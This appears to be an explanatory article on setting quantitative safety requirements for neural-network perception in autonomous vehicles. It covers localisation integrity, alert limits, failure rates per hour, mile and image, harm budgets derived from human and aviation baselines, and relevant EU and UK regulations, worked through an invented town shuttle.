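# Quantitative safety requirements for learned perception in autonomous navigation: tolerable localisation error and failure rates

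## What has to be specified, and why learned perception makes it hard

In autonomous navigation, a vehicle or mobile robot moves through its surroundings without a human at the controls. To move safely, it needs to know where it is and what is in its way. Developers now obtain much of this information from neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Learned perception* is the part of the vehicle or robot that uses these networks to estimate its position or detect objects around it. Because the networks are usually right but sometimes wrong, a quantitative safety requirement sets numerical limits on their errors, including how many metres the position estimate may be off, how many obstacles may be missed, and how long and how often such errors may occur.

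### From sensor to steering

In a driverless vehicle, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. Perception software turns the data into a world model, typically a list of nearby road users and other movable objects (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). Planning software uses this model to choose a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

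*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of positioning technologies, describes how errors in positioning and sensing pass into planning and control and can lead to an unsafe situation. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), a study from Ford, makes the stronger assumption that every localisation failure becomes a planning failure. This is pessimistic, since a planner could reject a position that jumps ten metres between two updates, but in a safety calculation it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

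One of perception's two tasks is localisation, which means finding the vehicle's own position. The system can do this from satellite signals, by matching lidar or camera data to a detailed map, or by comparing the current camera image with stored images of known places (visual place recognition). The *localisation error* is the distance in metres between the reported position and the true one. Engineers split it into a sideways (lateral) and a forward (longitudinal) part because a lane leaves far less room at the sides than ahead.

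Obstacle detection means finding the other things on the road, and it can go wrong in more ways. A detector can miss a cyclist (a false negative) or report an object that isn't there (a false positive). It can also detect a real object but get its speed wrong, or label a pedestrian as a cyclist.

The example here is an invented driverless shuttle in a town centre, with illustrative figures. It is 2.0 m wide and 4.8 m long, and it drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in lanes 3.0 m wide. Its perception software delivers 10 updates a second. To stop, it brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. The dimensions are ordinary. The mid-size Ford in Reid and colleagues' list of vehicles measures 1.85 m by 4.87 m, and 3.0 m is the width they use for a narrow local street. In the middle of its lane, the shuttle has 0.5 m to spare on each side. It travels 1 m between updates. Stopping takes 3 s and 17.5 m, including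 the 5 m it travels before the brakes act.

### Accuracy, integrity and availability

*Accuracy* describes typical performance. Engineers usually state it as the error that the system stays below 95% of the time. This figure gives no information about the other 5%, which for the shuttle is 1,800 updates an hour.

*Integrity* concerns those rare large errors. *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's reference work on satellite navigation, defines it as the trust a user can place in the information supplied, including the system's ability to warn users in time when they should not navigate by that information. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy at 95% but sets integrity requirements between 99.999% and 99.9999999%.

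Two lengths make integrity something a vehicle can act on. The *alert limit* is the largest position error at which the operation is still safe, and designers fix it in advance from the geometry of road and vehicle. The *protection level* is the system's own running estimate of the largest error it could be making, at a stated probability; how to compute it is a matter for the design of run-time monitors. The true error is unknown while the vehicle is moving, so the alarm has to depend on the protection level. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system raises an alarm and the vehicle must stop relying on its position. Four outcomes are possible:

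| | True error within the alert limit | True error beyond the alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection level within the alert limit: no alarm** | Safe operation | Undetected hazard |
| **Protection level beyond the alert limit: alarm** | False alarm | Justified alarm |

For services that locate pedestrians and cyclists, Saleh and colleagues report a required accuracy of 0.2 m at 95%, an alert limit of 0.4 m and an alarm within one second. With that alert limit, operation is safe if the true error is 0.1 m and the protection level is 0.3 m. If the protection level rises to 0.6 m while the true error stays at 0.1 m, the alarm is false. If the true error is 0.7 m and the protection level is 0.9 m, the alarm is justified. The dangerous case is a true error of 0.7 m with a protection level of 0.3 m, because the vehicle continues without an alarm.

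*Integrity risk* is the probability, per hour or per operation, of that undetected hazard. Suppliers' figures for it need careful reading, because Navipedia found no standard definition, and some engineers count an excessive error only if it lasts longer than the time allowed for the alarm. The table also doesn't show a near miss. If the true error is 0.35 m and the protection level is 0.25 m, the vehicle is still inside its alert limit, but the protection level has failed to bound the error. Satellite navigation engineers call this misleading information, and they call the undetected hazard hazardously misleading information.

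*Availability* is the share of time in which the protection level stays within the alert limit, allowing the vehicle to operate. Saleh and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the share of time in which the system can deliver a position at all. The stricter sense is the useful one here because it captures the trade-off with integrity risk. A designer can always reduce that risk by inflating the protection level, but this also reduces availability. In the extreme case, a shuttle that raised an alarm at every update would have no undetected hazards but could never operate.

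Engineers check recorded data by plotting each sample's true error against its protection level, in a chart called the Stanford diagram. This chart can look clean even when some measurements are faulty. In *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) recomputed positions for every possible subset of the satellites in view. On one bad day in the Canary Islands, the chart of all subsets showed a great deal of misleading information for a test system. The ordinary chart showed none, because the healthy satellites had masked the faulty measurements. Aviation has worked on such problems for decades, but the work is much newer in visual navigation. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024) notes that integrity monitoring has had little attention there.

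### Four ways to count failures

Engineers count failures per hour, per mile, per encounter or per image. Hardware reliability figures are usually per hour and accident statistics per mile. An *encounter* is an occasion when the vehicle must detect something and react, such as a pedestrian stepping into its path; older standards call this a "demand". Developers count failures per image when they test a network on a test set.

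Converting a failure rate per mile into a rate per hour depends on speed. Reid and colleagues allow localisation 10⁻⁹ failures per mile and multiply by speeds from 10 to 85 miles an hour, which gives between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They adopt the strictest value, 10⁻⁸. At the shuttle's 22 miles an hour, the same target per mile would permit about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Rates per unit of time are also easy to misread when the units differ. The requirements that Reid and colleagues collect from other industries include 10⁻⁵ per 3 hours for ships and 10⁻⁷ per 150 seconds for one kind of aircraft approach. These are equivalent to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which are close even though the original figures differ by a factor of 100.

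IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has separate tables for failures per demand and failures per hour. Its strictest level corresponds to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per demand, or between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics behind the standard, explains that converting a failure probability per demand into an hourly rate requires knowing how demands are distributed over time. If a pedestrian steps in front of the shuttle once an hour, the failure probability per encounter and the hourly failure rate are numerically equal. If this happens once in a hundred hours, the detector can fail a hundred times as often per encounter for the same hourly rate.

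The image is the most misleading unit for a failure rate. At 10 images a second, a system processes 36,000 an hour. A network that misses an object in one image out of 1,000 seems dependable, but it would miss 36 times an hour if an object were always in view. Conversely, a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, spread evenly over 36,000 images, would allow about 3 × 10⁻¹³ failures per image, which is far too low for any test to confirm. Neither calculation measures the danger, because an obstacle stays in view for many images and missing it in one seldom matters.

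Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, converts a system safety requirement into a permitted miss rate per image. The aircraft system in question uses a camera and a network to look for No Entry signs during taxiing and alert the crew. The safety analysis allows the alert to malfunction 10⁻³ times per flight hour. It allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight, and since an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, this becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one in 5,000. The network has 12 images in which to find a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. Assuming that misses are independent, Pai arrives at a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image.

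The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent between images. Pai concedes that it does not hold, since successive images show nearly the same scene. In the extreme case, a network finds a sign either in all 12 images or in none. With the same miss rate of 0.1 per image, it then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Pai therefore uses the independence assumption only to set the target and requires verification on real, correlated image sequences. This works as long as the testers check the limit per sign as well as per image.

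A figure's meaning depends just as much on operating conditions. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines recorded motorway traffic with perception data and estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can cause failures of the whole vehicle, because an error does harm only when the surrounding traffic is potentially dangerous. The percentage applies to that motorway traffic and assumes that misses do not depend on speed, which the paper describes as doubtful. The share could be quite different in a town full of pedestrians.

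### Why older safety practice fits badly

IEC (2022), an overview of IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides failures into random hardware failures, which come from the gradual degradation of parts, and systematic failures, which come from human mistakes such as software errors or omissions from the specification. Conventional standards set a permitted failure rate for hardware but only development process rules for software, which become stricter as the consequences of failure become worse. Civil aviation takes the same approach, and Pai points out that its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

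The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, follows the same pattern. At its strictest level it permits 10 random hardware failures in a billion hours, and Texas Instruments (2020), in a note for chip customers, confirms that the calculation excludes systematic failures. A computer could meet this limit while the network running on it overlooked a pedestrian every day. Reid and colleagues cite the same 10 in a billion hours in support of their target for localisation as a whole, although their target includes software failures and the ISO limit counts only random hardware failures.

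Process rules help less with learned perception than with ordinary software because they assume that someone can write down what the software should do, and nobody can completely describe how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Hoss and colleagues report this as a major obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to perception, since there is no full specification apart from the choice of a training set, and verification is incomplete without one. Even in simpler systems, specification problems were the primary cause of 44% of the 34 control-system incidents in a study that IEC cites. Newer documents take other approaches. ISO/PAS 21448 requires developers to identify conditions, such as bad weather, that can trigger hazardous behaviour in a vehicle with no broken parts. UL 4600 requires a reasoned safety case, with false negative and false positive rates among the evidence for perception. As Hoss and colleagues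 read them, neither document specifies how to carry out the tests.

That leaves the question of what a failure rate for a network could mean at all. A network that has stopped learning is fixed, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input. If it misses the pedestrian in a certain image, it will miss that pedestrian every time the identical image comes up. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure through the inputs:

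P(failure) = Σₓ w(x) · P(x)

Here x ranges over all possible inputs, P(x) is the relative frequency with which x occurs in service, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The only randomness is in which inputs occur, as described by P(x). *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes the same point about software in general, against engineers who conclude that because software failures are systematic, statistics has no place in analysing them.

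Suppose the shuttle's network misses every pedestrian who stands against a low sun, and no others. On a north–south route, one in 10,000 images of pedestrians might show someone against a low sun, compared with one in 500 on an east–west route (both figures are illustrative). The network's failure probability is then twenty times higher on the east–west route, although the network is the same. A failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the operator may use it.

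Nobody knows P(x) exactly, so developers estimate the sum from a sample of test images. The sample will probably omit inputs that nobody foresaw. Any failures on those inputs add to the true failure probability but not to the estimate.

Developers who want defensible numbers work from the top down, starting with the rate of harm the vehicle is allowed to cause. They divide this *harm budget* among localisation, detection and other functions. They then use these shares and the road geometry to set limits on localisation error, missed obstacles and time spent in an *unsafe state*, where one more ordinary event or the passage of time leads to harm. Next, they set requirements for the monitors that raise alarms during driving, decide how much credit to give redundant sensors and networks, and test whether the vehicle meets its limits. Deliberate attacks need a separate analysis, including how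 good an attack detector must be, because an attacker chooses the inputs, which are then no longer random draws from P(x). Finally, developers determine which of these numbers the evidence can justify.

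## Choosing the rate of harm the vehicle may cause

The top-level number in a safety requirement is a rate of harm to people, for example one serious injury in ten million hours of driving. Engineers can't derive this rate from the vehicle's design, because it is a judgement about how much risk people should accept in return for a transport service. They can start from the safety record of human drivers or of a safer industry such as aviation, from a budget for each class of injury, or from the law.

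### Safer than human drivers

A *positive risk balance* means that switching the automated system on lowers the risk, on average, compared with human driving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used this criterion for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They count injuries per hour at three levels of severity and require, at every level, that

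k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of injury events per hour, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The levels come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). "Light or worse" means grade 1 and above, "severe or worse" means grade 3 and above, and "fatal" means grade 5 and above.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident record of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving. The combined rate of severe injuries and deaths is then (140 + 10) / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The table applies the same counts to all three levels, with an illustrative safety factor of 2.

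| Injury level | Invented human rate per hour | Limit for the system with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each level includes everything worse than itself, which simplifies the mathematics. The probability of at least a light injury only rises with impact speed, whereas the probability of just a light injury rises and then falls, because violent crashes more often cause severe injury or death. Checking all three levels also prevents a vehicle from passing by trading many light injuries for a few deaths.

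For a real human baseline, *MTBF Model for AVs* uses German motorways in 2019. It counts 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km and assumes an average speed of 100 km/h:

252.8 × 10⁹ km ÷ 100 km/h = 2.53 × 10⁹ hours

2.53 × 10⁹ hours ÷ 19,980 accidents ≈ 1.27 × 10⁵ hours per accident

The paper rounds this to 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, equivalent to about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour. The accident count is doubtful because it may well include every accident in which someone was hurt, and most of those cause only slight injuries. If, for illustration, only a quarter of the accidents were severe, the interval between severe accidents would be about 500,000 hours and the human rate would be a quarter of the paper's figure.

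A human baseline is attractive mainly because it ties the target to a risk people already live with. It also has official support in Germany, where a government ethics commission quoted in the same paper held that licensing automated vehicles is unjustifiable unless they promise at least some reduction in harm. But the criterion doesn't determine the safety factor. *MTBF Model for AVs* suggests making the vehicle 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, a range wide enough to cover very different designs.

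Both sides of the inequality also have to count the same events. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. If such collisions caused half of the severe injuries in the human record, a developer who removed them only from the vehicle's record would make the vehicle look twice as safe as it is.

### As safe as flying

Reid and colleagues base their *target level of safety*, the rate of fatal crashes that the finished vehicle may not exceed, on commercial aviation. They aim for a hundredfold improvement on today's roads. In 2016, American roads had 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. Commercial aviation averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per aircraft mile between 2010 and 2015. Since a fatal road crash kills 1.09 people on average, the aviation figure corresponds to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, which Reid and colleagues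 round down to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

On these figures, the improvement is closer to fiftyfold than a hundredfold. The 2016 road rate was 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per mile, 54 times the target. Their second argument gives a similar factor. Driver error causes about 94% of crashes and vehicle part failures about 2%, so software that caused no more crashes than part failures do would improve on human drivers by a factor of about 47.

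Aviation is a persuasive model because it is a transport industry that has sustained such a low rate. Reid and colleagues attribute its record to strict training of air and ground crews, supporting infrastructure and mature standards. But a town shuttle has no equivalent of air traffic control, and it operates among pedestrians who do not report their routes in advance.

The comparison also depends on measuring risk by distance. An airliner at an illustrative 500 miles an hour would have 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at the rate above, while a car at 30 miles an hour would have 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The aircraft is therefore only about three times as safe as the car per hour, although it is 47 times as safe per mile. Distance is the fairer basis for passengers choosing how to make a journey, but hours are at least as relevant for a pedestrian who shares the street with a shuttle all day.

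Aviation also contributed a scale on which the tolerable probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. The following scale combines the typical consequences that Reid and colleagues give for each integrity level with their approximate mapping between industries.

| Consequence of the failure | Approximate tolerable rate per hour | Aviation design level |
|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | A |
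| One death | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | C |
| Material damage, at most minor injuries | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | D |
| Dissatisfied users only | No limit | E |

Certification guidance for airliners uses coarser steps, with limits of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. Each limit applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all displays, and an aircraft has many such conditions. The limits are therefore not directly comparable with a limit on total deaths or injuries. A developer who copied 10⁻⁹ from aviation as the total for a whole vehicle would be setting a stricter requirement than aviation does.

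Grading by severity is still useful on the road. A target for fatal crashes alone is poorly suited to a shuttle that never exceeds 36 km/h, because a collision at low speed is more likely to break someone's leg than to kill them.

### A separate budget for each class of harm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a fixed frequency limit for each class of consequence. Their example has three classes of injury and three classes of lesser trouble, such as dented bodywork or a fright that makes a cyclist swerve. Developers then sort every possible incident into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h, and estimate how much each type adds to each class. For every class j, the contributions of all n incident types must stay below the limit:

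f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

Here f(j,k) is the frequency with which incident type k produces a consequence of class j, and F(j) is the acceptable total for that class.

In one of their invented examples, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a shuttle had 10⁻⁶ such collisions per hour, and that the limits were 10⁻⁶ light and 2 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries per hour. The collisions would cause 7 × 10⁻⁷ light injuries per hour, which is within the limit, and 3 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries per hour, which exceeds it. The developer would have to cut slow collisions by at least a third, and by more if other types of incident also caused moderate injuries.

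Warg and colleagues designed the norm because the car industry's usual hazard analysis starts from a list of dangerous situations. For an automated vehicle that list is practically endless, and the vehicle's own decisions affect how often each situation arises. For example, a shuttle with weak brakes can drive more slowly and so need hard braking less often. A list of incident types, by contrast, can be complete by construction, because every collision involves some kind of road user at some impact speed. Developers still have to analyse situations when they design the vehicle to stay within the limits.

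Warg and colleagues give the norm a structure but no figures. They place what counts as safe enough between the level that society and customers will tolerate and the level the state of the art can reach. They concede that it may be controversial to write down how many people a vehicle may injure or kill per hour. But any vehicle on the road has such a rate whether or not its developer writes it down, and stating it allows regulators and the public to dispute it. A developer could combine the norm with a positive risk balance by setting each limit at the human rate divided by k.

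### Legal criteria in late 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, the main European text, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, derived from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

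*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, describes the figure in the footnote as an example, not a binding limit. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. They may choose another measure, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip, if they can justify it. The guidance suggests comparing automated shuttles with buses and robotaxis with taxis.

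This flexibility lets the company set a target that fits the service, which it could not do with a Europe-wide average. But the company gains from choosing a lenient baseline, so the approval authority has to examine that choice as carefully as the vehicle's results.

The regulation also contains requirements with no failure rate. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. A track test can show whether the vehicle does this in a given trial. But Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system can meet a detection requirement with a probability of 1, so the developer still needs to set a tolerable rate of failure in service.

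*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the rules in March 2026, changing the annex on compliance assessment and adding one on automated valet parking. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The regulation, which the database lists as No. 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers.

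Unlike the European footnote, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not give a number. It says the government must frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also harder to turn into a rate, because accident statistics are not broken down by driver competence. Ciuffo and colleagues identify the same gap in European data and warn that people involved in fatal accidents are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers.

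### Choosing the human baseline

The road type can change the baseline more than any safety factor. Motorways have no pedestrians or crossings, so their accident record includes almost none of the encounters that matter most for a town shuttle. Buses on the same streets at the same hours would give a better baseline, but a single town's buses may have too few serious accidents for a reliable rate. Narrowing the operational design domain can also tighten the target because, as Werling and colleagues note, a positive risk balance requires more of the system if human drivers have fewer accidents in the narrower domain. For example, a developer who avoids night driving to make the task easier must compare the vehicle with humans driving in daylight.

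Restricting the comparison to sober drivers lowers the human rate further. If drunk drivers cover 1% of the distance and cause 30% of serious injuries (illustrative figures), sober drivers cause 70% of the injuries over 99% of the distance, so their rate is about 71% of the average. A vehicle only slightly safer than the average driver would then be more dangerous than a sober one. Average drivers are still the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a fleet would prevent if it replaced a cross-section of today's traffic. Someone choosing between a driverless car and a taxi with a sober driver needs the comparison with sober drivers.

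Unreported crashes have the opposite effect. Reid and colleagues cite estimates that American police are not told about 24% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Correcting for this multiplies the recorded human rate by 1.3 for injury crashes and by 2.5 for property damage. An automated vehicle can log every contact, so comparing its complete log with police records makes the vehicle look worse than it is, especially for minor collisions. Serious injuries are a more reliable measure because they are less likely to go unreported, which is one reason to state the top target in terms of serious injuries.

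### Average risk and the people who bear it

Total injuries can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose a human-driven service causes 100 serious injuries in a given number of hours, 60 to occupants and 40 to pedestrians. Over the same hours, an automated replacement causes 10 to occupants and 50 to pedestrians. The total falls to 60, which would satisfy BMW's inequality even with a safety factor of 1.5. But pedestrians, who never chose to use the vehicle, are 25% more likely to be seriously injured.

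The European definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level of risk, so it would not by itself rule this out. Warg and colleagues argue that even if total deaths were low, society would hardly accept a design that assigned all of them to children because children are harder to avoid.

Separate limits for separate groups would prevent such transfers, but only if engineers can act on them. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, who bleed more dangerously than others but look the same to a camera, so the perception team could not design for a special limit for them. Children differ from adults in height and movement, so a developer can set a detection requirement for them and test it. For the shuttle, the sensible minimum is that pedestrians, cyclists and passengers each face no more risk than under the service it replaces, with a further check for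 children.

### Whether "safer than humans" is enough

Reid and colleagues assume that the public will accept automated vehicles only if they are safer than the drivers they replace, which makes parity a minimum. A large fleet shows why people might demand more. A thousand shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate 4 million hours and, at the German motorway rate, about 31 severe accidents a year. If they were twice as safe, they would still have about 15, all involving the same software. Newspapers and courts would treat these accidents as a pattern, and public anger could then end a service that was preventing injuries.

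A very strict target also has a drawback, because people continue to drive while developers work towards it. Suppose a developer could deploy those thousand shuttles now at ten times the safety of human drivers, or in five years at 77 times. During those five years, human drivers would have about 154 severe accidents and the earlier shuttles about 15. The better shuttles would then prevent fewer than three more accidents a year than the earlier ones, so they would need about fifty years to make up the difference. This calculation assumes that the early shuttles never improve and that their safety is known in advance. The second assumption is more doubtful, since a developer who believes the vehicle is ten times safer may be wrong by a factor of ten. A large safety factor partly protects against that mistake.

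### The shuttle's target

The shuttle's limit is 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour of operation. A serious injury means one rated severe or worse on the scale that Werling and colleagues use, which includes deaths. The limit covers passengers and everyone outside the vehicle. Like all the shuttle's figures, it is illustrative, and a real operator would have to justify it to an approval authority.

| Starting point | Harm counted | Rate per hour |
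|---|---|---|
| German motorway drivers, *MTBF Model for AVs* | Severe or fatal accidents | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Invented human record, Werling and colleagues | Severe injuries or worse | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Indicative EU figure of 2022 | Deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Aviation parity at 22 miles an hour, Reid and colleagues | Fatal crashes | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shuttle | Serious injuries, including deaths | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The motorway baseline is one severe accident in 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, and the shuttle's target is one serious injury in 10⁷ hours. The target is therefore about 77 times stricter (79 without rounding), near the upper end of the 10-to-100 range. The comparison is slightly uneven because the baseline counts accidents and the target counts injuries, and one accident can injure several people.

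A different baseline could make that factor much smaller. The motorway record is 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ severe accidents per kilometre. At the shuttle's 36 km/h, that is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, only 28 times the target. If a quarter of the recorded accidents were severe, the factor drops to 7, and the illustrative correction for sober drivers reduces it to 5. The target would still be stricter than the human rate after all three corrections, which is a good reason for choosing it over something closer to parity. The operator would need local data to compare the shuttle with a careful bus driver in the same town.

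The EU's indicative figure is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, but it counts only deaths. In the record that Werling and colleagues invented, one in 15 severe-or-worse injuries is fatal. At that ratio, the shuttle's limit would correspond to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which is one fifteenth of the EU figure and close to aviation parity.

Every later failure budget for the shuttle derives from this target rate of harm, so changing the target changes them all in proportion. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, which considers missed objects on German motorways, a target of one severe collision in 10⁶ hours allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe perception misses per hour, and a target of one in 10⁷ hours allows 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the town council demanded 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour instead of 10⁻⁷, the permitted failure rates for localisation and detection would also fall tenfold. The shuttle's alert limit in metres would stay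 the same, but the position error could exceed it without an alarm only a tenth as often.

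## Dividing the harm budget among localisation, detection and the rest

The engineers who build the shuttle's localisation cannot test it directly against a limit of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, because they measure position errors, not injuries. They need to know how much of that limit is allotted to localisation and how many serious injuries a localisation failure causes on average. Dividing the allotment by this average gives the permitted rate of localisation failures. Engineers working on obstacle detection need the corresponding numbers for missed obstacles.

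### Converting injuries into failures

Werling and colleagues use one formula for short events and another for continuous tasks. A short event is something like a car cutting in ahead, to which the vehicle must react at once. The formula is

injuries per hour = λ(s) × p(b) × p(c) × p(i)

Here λ(s) is the number of times per hour that the scenario occurs, p(b) is the probability that the vehicle behaves wrongly in that scenario, p(c) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision, and p(i) is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the relevant severity.

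A continuous task, such as following a truck, can fail at any moment while it lasts. The formula then becomes

injuries per hour = p(s) × λ(b) × p(c) × p(i)

where p(s) is the share of driving time that the vehicle spends on the task and λ(b) is the number of failures per hour during that time.

Developers mostly use the formulas backwards, starting from a permitted injury rate. In one of BMW's simplified examples, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to notice the obstacle. This happens once in 50 hours. A car that doesn't react always collides, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the car never reacted, there would be 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³ fatal collisions per hour. If the developers reserve 10⁻⁹ per hour for this scenario, the car may fail to react in 10⁻⁹ ÷ (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases, or once in two million.

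Some scenarios are so rare that the vehicle needs no protection against them. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap between the automated car and the car ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes severe injury, the rate is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which they accept. In another example, automatic lane changing would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so they advise leaving the feature out. Developers can move harm budget from one scenario to another once they know how well the system performs.

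ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards that arise when no part is broken, has a similar formula in an annex. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses it to turn a limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found three faults in the formula. One is that its probabilities omit some of the conditions they depend on. For example, the chance of injury depends on what the vehicle did wrong as well as on the loss of control that followed. Another is that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same injury. Sheets of ice falling from a truck may hit the car because it was following too closely or because it swerved badly, and both failures must fit within one budget.

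The third fault is assuming that the probabilities do not depend on the vehicle. A system that works only behind other traffic will meet more trucks than one that drives alone, so a developer cannot simply copy an encounter rate from human drivers.

### Reid's chain from fatal crashes to localisation failures

Reid and colleagues divide their budget from the top without listing scenarios. They start from their target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile and assume that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash. They then give equal shares to the software that replaces the driver and to the rest of the vehicle:

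2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.01 × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)

The software may therefore fail at most 10⁻⁸ times per mile. Localisation gets a tenth of that, 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, because planning and control depend on its output and also need a share of the budget for their own failures. The localisation figure is then converted to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The ratio of one fatal crash per hundred failures comes from police records. American roads had one fatal crash for every 172 reported crashes, and commercial aviation had one fatal accident for every 14. Reid and colleagues consider one in a hundred cautious, since many minor incidents are never reported to the police, and believe it is correct to within a factor of ten for most driving.

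It is less clear that the ratio errs on the safe side. Police records describe crashes of human drivers, who often brake or swerve before the impact. A vehicle with an undetected position error could enter the oncoming lane at full speed without doing either. On an empty road, however, the same error would harm nobody. The true ratio for localisation failures could therefore be higher or lower than one in a hundred, and crash records alone are not enough to determine it.

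Splitting the budget equally between vehicle parts and software would require the parts to become nearly four times as reliable as they are now. Reid and colleagues estimate that parts cause about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, and they take this as a sign that 10⁻⁸ is within reach. But at one fatal crash per hundred failures, the present rate would produce 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, almost twice the target for the whole vehicle.

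Reid and colleagues allocate a tenth of the software budget to localisation without supporting data, and present this as one possible allocation. Doubling the share would double the permitted failure rate. The conversion to an hourly limit uses the lowest speed in a range of 10 to 85 miles an hour, so the limit is 8.5 times as strict as necessary at the top speed and 2.2 times as strict as necessary at the shuttle's speed.

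### Using traffic data to set a limit on missed objects

*MTBF Model for AVs*, by Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, uses recorded traffic instead of the crash ratio. It multiplies the rate of severe perception misses by the probability that the surrounding traffic is dangerous at that moment. The traffic data come from HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways.

In the model, a situation is dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down or the following car could reach it within five seconds. The probability depends on speed.

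| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

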